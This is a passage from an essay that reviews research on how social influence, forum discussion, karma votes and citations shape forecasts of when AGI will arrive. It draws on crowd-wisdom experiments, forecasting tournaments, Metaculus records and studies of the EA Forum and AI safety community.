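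Forums may also have influenced participants before the studies began. The concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, so many had probably been reading the main arguments for years. If that reading had raised some of their estimates from 2% to 25%, a study that started in April 2023 would record only the 25% and the small change afterwards.

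## Experiments on social influence in groups

The debates about AI risk showed whether people changed their minds, but no one can yet tell whether their forecasts for 2100 became more accurate. Psychologists and sociologists avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers they know or soon will, such as the height of a building or the outcome of an election. They can also randomly assign who sees or talks to whom. Most of these experiments aren't about AI, but each isolates a feature of online discussion.

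### Seeing other people's numbers

Anyone who opens a question on Metaculus sees the community's median forecast. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how this kind of information affects people's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' estimates, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. The researchers randomised which questions came with which information.

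When students could see other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also tended to be further from the middle of the group's estimates. A range around the middle had to include about one more estimate at each end to contain the truth than in groups that couldn't see others' estimates. Even so, the students who saw others' estimates became more confident than those who didn't.

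The students became more accurate on average, since the spread of their estimates narrowed while the collective error stayed the same, though Lorenz and colleagues stress the harm to the crowd. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain in groups of six who judged proportions. Their median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after one exchange, and only to 9.8 after a second.

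The kind of average shown to a group matters too. When the Zurich students first estimated how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, their mean was 838 and their median 170, while the true figure was 198. A few enormous guesses had pulled up the mean. AI timelines are skewed in the same direction. The eight people in Toby Ord's 2017 exercise at Oxford had a median AGI date of 2034, but the mean of their dates was about 2041. Showing them the mean instead of the median would have given them a date about seven years later to move towards.

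### Who sees whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network (where one person has far more influence than the rest) or a control group, and randomised each person's position in the network. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. The group's estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

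The same exchange of numbers can have either effect. For example, suppose a biscuit contains 100 calories and five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, for an average of 70.

| What people do next | New guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70 |
| People with better guesses move less | 68, 67, 70, 77, 88 | 74 |
| People with worse guesses move less | 52, 63, 70, 73, 72 | 66 |
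| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 50 | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 90 | 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 80 |

If everyone is equally willing to move, the average stays the same. It improves when the people who know more change their guesses less, which is plausible for calories, since someone who reads food labels has reason to trust her own guess. In the centralised cases, the result depends almost entirely on who is in the middle. If the person who said 50 and the person who said 90 are equally likely to be in the middle, the expected average is still 70, but the expected squared error rises from 900 to 1,000.

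In the university's announcement, *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), Centola warned against letting "opinion leaders rule the crowd". In a later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), he called centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Respondents to Clarke's survey on deference were in a fairly centralised network, since so many of them relied on Cotra and a few others. But they had chosen Cotra because she had studied the question for a long time, whereas Becker and colleagues filled the central position at random. Becker and colleagues' result therefore shows the danger of having one influential person more clearly than the danger of having a well-informed one.

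Centralisation can't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no clear improvement, because none of their students was central. The two results may be closer than they look, since the collective error in Zurich did fall slightly, mainly when students saw the average, and some statistical tests supported this. With only 24 groups in each condition, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that the fall was partly luck, because most students had guessed too low and the inflated mean happened to raise their guesses towards the truth.

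Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that whether social influence helps in a given network depends on how people's estimates are spread before they see each other's.

The type of question also affects how accurate a group is. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which anonymous participants saw some of each other's answers. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how often people gave a wrong answer with confidence, and most of the learning came from participants who were willing to say they were undecided. On such questions, people who refuse to change their answers may be the worse guessers, as in the third row of the table. Until AGI arrives, no one can say whether its arrival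 is a tricky question in this sense.

### Adding reasons to the numbers

Forum users usually give reasons along with their predicted dates. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that the Zurich students had gained so little because they saw numbers without explanation. They gave American undergraduates 16 questions, such as the height of the tallest building. About 92 students worked alone and estimated each answer twice. Nearly 200 others, in groups of eight to ten, discussed each question in an online chat for 90 seconds between their two estimates.

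The students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Those who talked improved on 12 of the 16, and their estimates moved closer together on nearly all of them. Among students whose pay depended on their own accuracy, those who talked earned an average of $4.60 in accuracy bonuses, compared with $3.71 for those who worked alone.

This contradicts the Zurich experiment less than it seems to. Gürçay and colleagues measured the errors of individuals, which must also have fallen in Zurich, while Lorenz and colleagues were mainly interested in the error of the group's average. The chat page also displayed every member's first estimate and level of confidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the reasons members gave and how much from these numbers.

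The Delphi method, an older technique, also combines the two. Members of a group answer anonymously, a moderator shows them the group's answers and often its reasons, and they answer again. Gürçay and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi groups usually beat both independent individuals and ordinary discussion groups. On a forum, readers know who wrote each argument, so they may give a famous forecaster's reasons more weight than the same reasons from a stranger.

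Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, studied spoken discussion on a much larger scale, with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, plus a moderator who only wrote down the answers, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

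The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. People's own estimates improved too, and individual error fell by an average of 31% on the questions they had discussed. On the other four questions, averaging the second estimates instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3%, so answering a second time can't explain the gain. But the researchers did not randomise which questions people discussed, and only 280 of about 950 groups returned complete answers. They later repeated the procedure with 100 students in a laboratory, and the average of four groups was again more accurate than the average of all 5,180 people answering alone.

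Discussion made estimates within each group more alike but widened the differences between groups' averages, which matters when combining forecasts. After the discussions, combining the estimates of five people from five different groups was more accurate on average than combining everyone's initial estimates. Choosing people from separate groups rather than the same group reduced the error by 26%.

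Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules for combining the initial estimates, such as averaging them or picking the most confident person's. All seven did worse than the groups' actual answers, so the groups were not simply applying one of these rules. The laboratory students said they had mostly "shared arguments and reasoned together", rating that description 7.7 out of 10 on average, but they also gave between 6 and 7 to following whoever sounded most confident. On a forum, someone who writes fluently and never hedges could have a similar advantage.

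When an AI forecast appears on both Substack and the EA Forum, the two comment sections roughly resemble separate discussion groups. Keeping the discussions separate can prevent them from sharing the same errors, but only if the same few people don't lead both. Someone combining five AGI forecasts would do better to take one from each of five groups that rarely talk to each other than to take all five from LessWrong regulars.

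More recent work also favours small groups. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies people and AI systems as judges of debates, with three or four people in each all-human group. The people corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI models did not. The paper also cites a 2019 finding that social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised despite political biases, and a 2023 finding that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach correct conclusions when biases are involved. The study's judges assessed arguments rather than making forecasts, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasters who discuss their predicted dates with a chatbot.

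### A random first vote

Forum readers also see what others think of a comment before they judge it themselves. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much this matters by manipulating votes on a real news site. The researchers can't name the site, but Aral told MIT News (*How online ratings affect your judgment*) that it works much like Reddit. Over five months, the team randomly gave 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote as soon as they appeared.

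According to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a false upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The effect accumulated, raising the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them. How strongly readers followed earlier votes depended on the topic and on whether they were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

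Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, described the result as path dependence, meaning that the order of events affects the outcome. Two equally good comments can finish with different scores because of who voted first. Ranking comments by karma, as LessWrong and the EA Forum do, could add to the effect by showing the higher-scoring comment to more readers. But because users corrected false downvotes, one hostile early vote might not keep criticism of a popular forecast from being seen.

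The LessWrong post *Meta* applied the experiment to the forum's own karma system. Its author had strictly opposed scoring comments, but changed their mind after seeing how well LessWrong's members used the scores. Members may indeed use them well, and may also be more careful than readers of a news site. But the experiment shows only that an early vote can change a comment's score, not that it changes anyone's view of the subject, because nobody asked the news readers what they believed. A reader may find a highly rated argument for AGI by 2030 at the top of a thread and still disagree with it.

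### Forecasting in teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to AI forecasting, because the participants had to predict real events. An American intelligence research agency sponsored the tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2013. Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked.

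In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25 people, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasons. They scored everyone with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

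| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Year 1: in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2: alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

*Average Brier scores on questions open for at least a month. Apart from the superforecasters, these are people without training in probability.*

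Across all the questions and forecasters, people who saw others' forecasts did better than those who worked alone, and teams did better still. The teams' advantage usually grew as the event approached. In the first year it rose from 0.02 in the first week of a question to 0.09 in the last, perhaps because the members had more news to share by then. The first-week scores are more relevant to forecasting an event that may be decades away. In the second year, teams were already 0.08 ahead in the first week, so not all of their advantage came from late news.

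The teams also received training in explaining forecasts, criticising constructively and working together, so the comparison measures the combined effect of discussion and this training. Within teams, people who commented more were more accurate, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so the number of comments accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The keenest members may have both commented more and done more research. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed forecasting teams' conversations and found that cooperative teams and teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities did better. Since nobody assigned teams to cooperate, this could also reflect who was on them.

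The elite teams contained the best 2% of forecasters from the first year. They predicted far better than everyone else and made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers had none of these top forecasters work alone for comparison, so the elite teams' success doesn't show how much talented forecasters gain from each other. Discussion also did not protect teams against surprises. When a fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December 2011, which settled a question about lethal clashes at sea, the trained teams scored 1.44, slightly worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

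Researchers now dispute whether working in teams improved people's forecasting ability. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with a model that tries to separate skill from other influences on the scores. Once they controlled for these influences, the benefits of teams and training shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers summarises the objection that participants could choose the easier questions and wait to forecast until the answer was nearly clear.

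Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are part of being a good forecaster. The original analysis also compared people with others who answered the same questions, and teams kept their advantage after the researchers controlled for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Mellers has proposed that she and her critics settle the matter with a tournament where everyone answers every question within the same period. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also lists collaborative teams among the predictors of accuracy, but it covers the same 199 events, so it isn't an independent replication.

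The critics' objection is more serious for AI timelines than for the tournament. Forecasters in a contest can sensibly wait for more information, but someone who has to choose a career or fund a research programme can't wait until a week before AGI arrives. If much of the teams' advantage came from timing, forum discussion may help less with long-range forecasts than the table suggests.

### Forecasting without feedback

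The questions in these experiments had definite answers. People who regularly find out whether they were right can learn how much to trust themselves and each other. Nobody has had that feedback on predictions of when AGI will arrive, so how far the results apply to AI timelines depends on what produced them.

Estimates converge and confidence rises even without feedback. Lorenz and colleagues revealed the right answer only after the fifth estimate, and both effects had appeared by then. They also found that social influence did less harm on easier questions and when people were surer of their answers. Questions about AI's future are hard and uncertain, so there is little reason to expect AI forecasters to be immune. Herding in votes also occurs without feedback, since the news readers were rating comments that had no correct score.

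The benefits of discussion are harder to carry over to AI forecasts. Participants in Buenos Aires improved without learning any answers between their estimates, so a group doesn't need immediate feedback to gain from talking. But most adults have learned over many years roughly how tall buildings are and how many people live in cities, so they can tell a sensible argument about them from a silly one. Navajas and colleagues limit their own conclusion to general-knowledge questions, "where it is easy to judge the correctness of the group choice". Listeners have much less knowledge against which to check an argument about how AI will speed up its own development.

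The same problem arises when people exchange numerical estimates. In the biscuit example, the average improves because people who know more about calories revise their estimates less. A forecaster who refuses to revise her AGI forecast of 2030 may know more about AI than her critics, or she may just be stubborn. If confidence about AGI has little to do with accuracy, discussion will pull the community's forecasts towards those of its most stubborn members.

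Sampling from separate groups still has a statistical advantage without feedback, as long as the groups make different mistakes. In Buenos Aires, strangers across an auditorium could not copy each other's discussions. But five circles of AI forecasters who all rely on METR's measurements would share any error in those measurements, even if members of different circles rarely met.

The tournament forecasters got regular feedback from their own Brier scores and from leader boards showing the best scores in each condition. People who worked alone saw their scores too, so feedback by itself can't explain why teams did better. It may still have helped teams more, because their members could learn whose reasoning tended to produce accurate forecasts. The experiment can't settle this, since forecasters in every condition received scores. Researchers could test it by hiding the scores from a random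 half of the teams.

Teams that forecast next year's benchmark results or AI companies' revenue soon learn how accurate they were, so the tournament's findings should apply best to them. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had few known outcomes to help them tell the better forecasters from the more confident ones during the debate, because the institute scored even their near-term forecasts years later.

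## Forecast histories, votes and text as data

Metaculus keeps a history of the community's forecast on each question, and LessWrong and the EA Forum keep posts, comments and karma scores going back years. These records cover far more people and arguments than any experiment on AI forecasts. But nobody randomly assigned users to read particular posts or see each other's forecasts, so researchers looking for influence have to rule out other reasons people changed their minds.

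### Do Metaculus forecasters copy the median?

Metaculus awards points for forecasts. Critics have complained that members can collect points by forecasting close to the community's median without researching the question. A contributor to the EA Forum tested this on yes-or-no questions that had been settled in less than a year.

The test measured the range of the middle half of the forecasts, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. If newcomers increasingly copy the median, this range should narrow as more people answer.

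| Forecasters so far | Average width of the middle half (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 |
| 4 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 21.1 |
| 16 | 20.5 |
| 32 | 20.9 |

The range hardly changed after the first four forecasters. The median kept moving, by an average of 7.2 points as the number of forecasters grew from 8 to 16 and by 7.4 points as it grew from 16 to 32. The contributor saw little sign of herding, or at least no sign that it increases as more people join.

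The test could easily miss copying at a constant rate. Suppose one forecaster in three always enters the median and the other two forecast independently. The middle half of all the forecasts then covers only the middle quarter of the independent ones. But that range is about as wide with 300 forecasters as with 3,000, so the results would look like those in the table.

A commenter on the post found that people strongly prefer to enter multiples of five, which makes copying hard to detect. If the median is 70% and many people enter 70%, some may have copied it and others may have rounded 68% or 71%. The commenter therefore looked at questions where the median was not a multiple of five and found that people still favoured the median. This is some evidence of copying, but forecasts also cluster around the median when people independently reach similar views. To show copying, a median of 67%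 would have to attract clearly more forecasts than 66% and 68% do.

Neither the contributor nor the commenter could follow individual members, because Metaculus's public data included only some of the past values of each question's overall forecast. With every member's forecasts and the times they entered them, a researcher could check whether someone who forecast 40% tends to move up after the median rises to 60%. But the same news might have moved both. Hiding the median from a random half of the members would show whether they were responding to the median or to the news.

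The contributor also measured how accuracy changed as more people answered. On 163 questions, the average Brier score of the community's forecast fell from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. (This version of the score is half the one used in the geopolitical tournament, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.) Some of the improvement must have come from the passage of time, since later forecasters had usually seen more news.

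Slow improvement in accuracy beyond the first ten forecasters is not evidence of copying either, because forecasters who read the same news would make correlated errors even if none of them had seen the median. If the correlation is 0.3, ten forecasters provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and 32 provide only as much as 3.1.

The results may not apply to AGI. The contributor left out questions that took longer than a year to resolve, on which Metaculus had done worse, and questions whose answer is a date or a quantity. The answer to each of the main AGI questions is a date that is probably years away. Copying the median is also more tempting on these questions, since a member who has no idea when AGI will arrive can't look up a poll or a base rate.

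### The AGI dates on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The first, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a very hard Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation. According to a LessWrong post copied by Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI and its risks, the system must also assemble a complicated model car and score highly on two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of programming. The other question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, is about a less capable system.

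In 2023 the Metaculus community's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had predicted in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open, though one miss doesn't discredit a median forecast.

| Date of record | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
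|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

*Median dates. The December 2024 records are archived pages, whose figures may be somewhat older.*

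The median for weakly general AI moved 18 months later between December 2024 and June 2026, so it was two years away on both dates. By late October 2026 it was ten months away. The median for general AI also moved later between early 2025 and early 2026, and then moved 22 months earlier. These shifts are small compared with the community's uncertainty, since the middle half of its October forecast for general AI ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

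A forecaster's median date for AGI moves later over time even if she learns nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived yet. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so her median is five years away. After a year without AGI, she spreads her probability evenly over the remaining nine years, and her median is now 5.5 years from when she started. It has moved half a year later without her becoming more skeptical about AI.

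The median also depends on who has updated recently, since Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. Some older forecasts may be badly out of date. On 26 October 2026, the 25th percentile date for weakly general AI was 23 September, a month in the past. Some members had probably not updated their forecasts, though others may have thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify.

Different questions attract different forecasters too. In October, Metaculus members expected superintelligence to follow weakly general AI by a median of 28 months. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The forecasts aren't necessarily inconsistent, because medians don't generally add up this way and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. But combining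 the medians can produce a forecast that hardly anyone holds.

Prominent forecasters did not always change their forecasts in the same direction as Metaculus. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most of the well-known forecasters it tracked moved to later dates during 2025, as Metaculus did. They included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Only Todd moved to an earlier date that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, but in June the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was still 18 months later than at the end of 2024. Metaculus members therefore don't seem to follow prominent writers closely, but the records are too sparse to show whether they followed after a delay.

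### Measuring the effect of one publication

An event study compares forecasts just before and after a dated event. AI 2027 seems a good candidate because it appeared on 3 April 2025 and reached a large audience within weeks, but the result depends heavily on the dates compared. The median forecast date for general AI had already become 21 months earlier between the December 2024 and February 2025 records, so a study starting in December might attribute that change to AI 2027. Comparing February 2025 with March 2026 would suggest that AI 2027 had persuaded people to expect AGI 29 months later than before.

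A better study would use daily records from the few weeks around AI 2027's publication on 3 April, though two other events make even this difficult. METR published its paper on time horizons in March, and members who visit Metaculus once a month might not have reacted to it until April. OpenAI then released its o3 model on 16 April, 13 days after AI 2027 came out. Some forecasters had also read drafts of AI 2027 and may have changed their forecasts before it was published.

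A comparison question would help. The ideal one would respond to METR's paper and other AI news as much as the AGI question does, but not to AI 2027. It might ask about an AI achievement on which the scenario makes no prediction. The estimated effect is then:

effect = change in the AGI date − change in the comparison date

Suppose that between 2 and 15 April the AGI median moved six months earlier and the comparison median moved four months earlier. The study would attribute the two-month difference to AI 2027, assuming that the two medians would otherwise have moved by the same amount. To test that assumption, the researcher could repeat the calculation for every two-week period in the previous year. If two-month differences were common when nothing like AI 2027 had appeared, the April difference would be weak evidence that AI 2027 had an effect.

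Timestamps showing when each member first opened AI 2027 would allow a stronger test, because some people read it in the first week and others heard of it months later from a video. If members tended to change their forecasts in the days after they opened it, regardless of the date, o3 could not explain the whole pattern. But people also choose when to read. Someone alarmed by o3 might look up AI 2027 that evening and change her forecast the next morning, even though she would have changed it without reading the scenario.

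Metaculus could solve this problem by showing a link to the next such scenario to a random half of its AGI forecasters. Suppose 30% of that half read it, compared with 10% of the rest, and their average AGI date is one month earlier than the others'. The link added 20 readers per hundred forecasters, so reading the scenario moved those readers' dates earlier by an average of five months (1/0.2). This estimate assumes that the link changes forecasts only by getting people to read the scenario. A member who sees a title like "AI 2027" and moves her date to 2027 without clicking would violate that assumption.

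Even a clean estimate would not show what had persuaded people. AI 2027's timelines model extrapolated METR's trend, so a reader who moved her forecast earlier might have first seen METR's data there and been convinced by it. She might also have trusted the scenario's authors, or found AGI easier to imagine after reading a story about it. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving some people only METR's chart and others the whole scenario.

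The causes of forecast changes in November 2026 would be at least as hard to separate. METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's update and several talks by Christiano came close together. Zvi, who covered all three, thought many people were correcting their earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own pace. If he is right, an event study would attribute the change to METR's report, which prompted it, even though most of the reasons for it were already available.

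### Taking arguments apart

Dates and probabilities don't record people's reasons. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong, three researchers at business schools, used language models to extract those reasons from 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with many prominent people in AI.

The analysis had four main steps:

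1. The models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises that support them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and produced a final version. It could include premises that the guest had left unstated.
3. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.
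4. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed and identified the "root" clashes, which would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Of the 9,182 pairs they compared, 82% contradicted each other.

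| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

*Averages over contradictory pairs about existential risk. Definitions make up the rest.*

Guests talked a lot about facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed more about predictions and causes. For example, the models found three underlying disagreements between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. The first was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second was whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible. The third was whether people's past success in countering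 new technologies is relevant when a single failure could be final.

In the debate about jobs, nearly half the root clashes concerned forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, value judgements and definitions seemed to play a larger part, such as whether a friendship with a machine counts as real. But there were too few arguments about companions for that difference to be statistically significant.

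Koçak and colleagues note that their results match those of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, which also found that the two sides disagreed mainly about how the world works, not about values. They suggest that evidence can gradually settle disagreements about forecasts. The institute's results are less encouraging, since none of the near-term events it examined would have closed much of the gap between the two sides. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the future, but it may not be clear who is right until someone builds a superintelligence.

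Koçak and colleagues tested the extraction by having two doctoral students analyse 30 of the summaries themselves and then check the models' versions. The students fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning and found nothing invented. This was better than an earlier round, in which at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. Both rounds used the same 30 summaries, so the second did not test the extraction on new material. The students also worked from model-written summaries, so they could not have noticed if one misrepresented what the guest had said.

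The students checked the arguments but not the clashes between them, on which the main results depend. Sorting clashes by type takes judgement. For instance, the models classed the dispute over whether past countermeasures are relevant to AI as factual, but it could equally be classed as causal or as a forecast. Frequent agreement between the models would be only weak evidence that their classifications were right, because they could share the same biases, just as the three models in Spiro's study made similar forecasting errors.

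The 9,182 pairs also contain far less information than the same number of independent pairs would, since each conclusion appears in about a hundred of them. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this by resampling the conclusions, and the main differences in the table remained statistically significant.

Another problem is that the pairs don't account for time. One compares the investor Ray Dalio in episode 54 with OpenAI's Sam Altman in episode 367. If Dalio changed his mind in between, the models would still classify the pair as a disagreement. For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues excluded 40 pairs in which the same person reached both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion. Those pairs might reveal changes of mind, although some guests may have been optimistic about one danger and pessimistic about another in the same interview.

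The method can show where two people's stated arguments diverge, even if they have never met, but not whether either would persuade the other or whether a guest's stated reasons are the ones that convinced them.

### Mapping attention on the EA Forum

Forums also record who replies to whom. Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Brooks ranked authors with PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the post's author, and links from people whose own posts attracted many comments counted for more.

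The top author was Toby Tremlett, whose job is to encourage good discussion on the forum. Vasco Grilo, who writes a lot about animal welfare, scored 8.9 times as high as Open Philanthropy, which ranked 37th. The ranking measures how much discussion an author attracts, so it is a poor guide to influence on AI timelines. It covers every subject on the forum, and comments refuting a post count as much as those agreeing with it. A donor can also influence readers through its grants without attracting many comments.

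A researcher could study influence on AI timelines by keeping only the threads about forecasts and recording whether each reply agrees, objects or gives a new date. The forum's agreement votes would give a rough idea of the views of readers who don't reply, though early votes may sway later ones.

Brooks also used the text of comments to find pairs of authors who write in similar ways or about similar subjects. One pair was Matthew Barnett, the forecaster with a 2045 median, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A language model described them as sharing an interest in the moral status of AI and a habit of questioning assumptions. Similar text is weak evidence that two people hold similar views, and even weaker evidence that one influenced the other, since people who argue about AI for months will use many of the same words.

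His colleague Alejandro Botas had language models grade every fourth post from 1 to 10 for qualities such as sound reasoning and good evidence, then compared the grades with the posts' karma. The grades matched karma more closely when the models were more capable or the instructions more careful. Botas took this as a sign that the grades partly track quality, but acknowledged that karma is a flawed measure and that philosophers' grades would make a better test.

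The check can't show whether a model judges arguments well or only predicts what forum members like. If members give too much karma to famous authors, a model that did the same would match karma better than one that ignored fame, and would look like the better grader. Botas found that the grades correlated with the models' estimates of how famous the author was, more strongly than with measures such as how clickable the title was. This may be because famous authors write better posts, or because the models recognise them and give them higher grades.

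The team then used the qualities most correlated with karma to build AI reviewers that comment on writers' drafts. If many authors follow this advice, their posts may become clearer and better argued, but they will also become more alike in the ways voters already reward. Karma will then be even less useful as an independent check on the graders.

### What a citation shows

Research papers cite forum posts, so citations can be used to trace online arguments into more formal work. In August 2022, for example, Cotra published a post in which she moved her median to 2040. The same month, McAleese (2022) cited the Alignment Forum copy in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. He asked whether delaying superintelligent AI would make an existential catastrophe less likely overall, since a delay gives people more time to solve alignment but leaves them exposed to other dangers for longer.

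McAleese summarised four forecasts in a table:

| Source he cited | 50% chance by | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey from 2014 | 2040 | Human-level |
| Second expert survey | 2066 | Human-level |
| Metaculus | 2041 | AGI |
| Cotra | 2040 | Transformative |

In the table, Cotra's personal forecast looked much like a survey result, without her reasons or her lower bar for what counted as transformative. The second survey's date, 2066, also appeared without its context. McAleese got it by adding 50 years to 2016, but the survey in his reference list is from 2022. Someone who copied the table would repeat both problems.

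The table also makes the forecasts look more independent than they may have been. Cotra's original report had been online for two years, and many Metaculus members had probably read it or a summary of it. If so, the forecasts of 2040 and 2041 were not independent evidence for a date around then.

Cotra's date made almost no difference to McAleese's conclusions. He needed to assume only that superintelligence would probably arrive this century, and her old median of 2050 would also have supported that. He took his 10% estimate of the risk by 2100 from a book by Toby Ord. For the effect of delay, he used his own rough guess that each extra year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

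A citation count would still treat this citation like any other. People cite a forum post because it persuaded them, but also to give background, credit an idea, or dispute the post. Some influence leaves no written record, as when a reader of AI 2027 privately revises her forecast, or a researcher picks up a date from colleagues and forgets where it came from.

Citation tracing is more informative when a researcher can remove the cited claim and see what changes. Researchers could compare drafts from before and after a post appeared, or ask authors what they would have concluded without it. Published models make this easier because a researcher can replace the cited numbers and rerun the model, as Crox did with Davidson's. The newer numbers clearly changed that model's result, but the rerun doesn't show whether they changed anyone's beliefs.

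## Ethnography and the route from forums to institutions

Citations don't show many of the jobs, grants and friendships that connect forum writers to decision-makers. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton described these connections in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), a study of how people worried about AI risk built a community and kept it going.

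### The First Monday study

Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) have merged into one "epistemic community". They mean a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The label is neutral, and would probably fit cardiologists too. Such a community becomes a concern when its members start to accept or reject claims based on the group's values.

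In an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*), Ahmed said that her team started with a list of grants from the Future Fund and also looked early on at the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group. Sam Bankman-Fried was giving money to AI safety in 2022 through the fund, which was part of the charitable arm of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Many of the people the team came across had studied computer science, engineering or mathematics and had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

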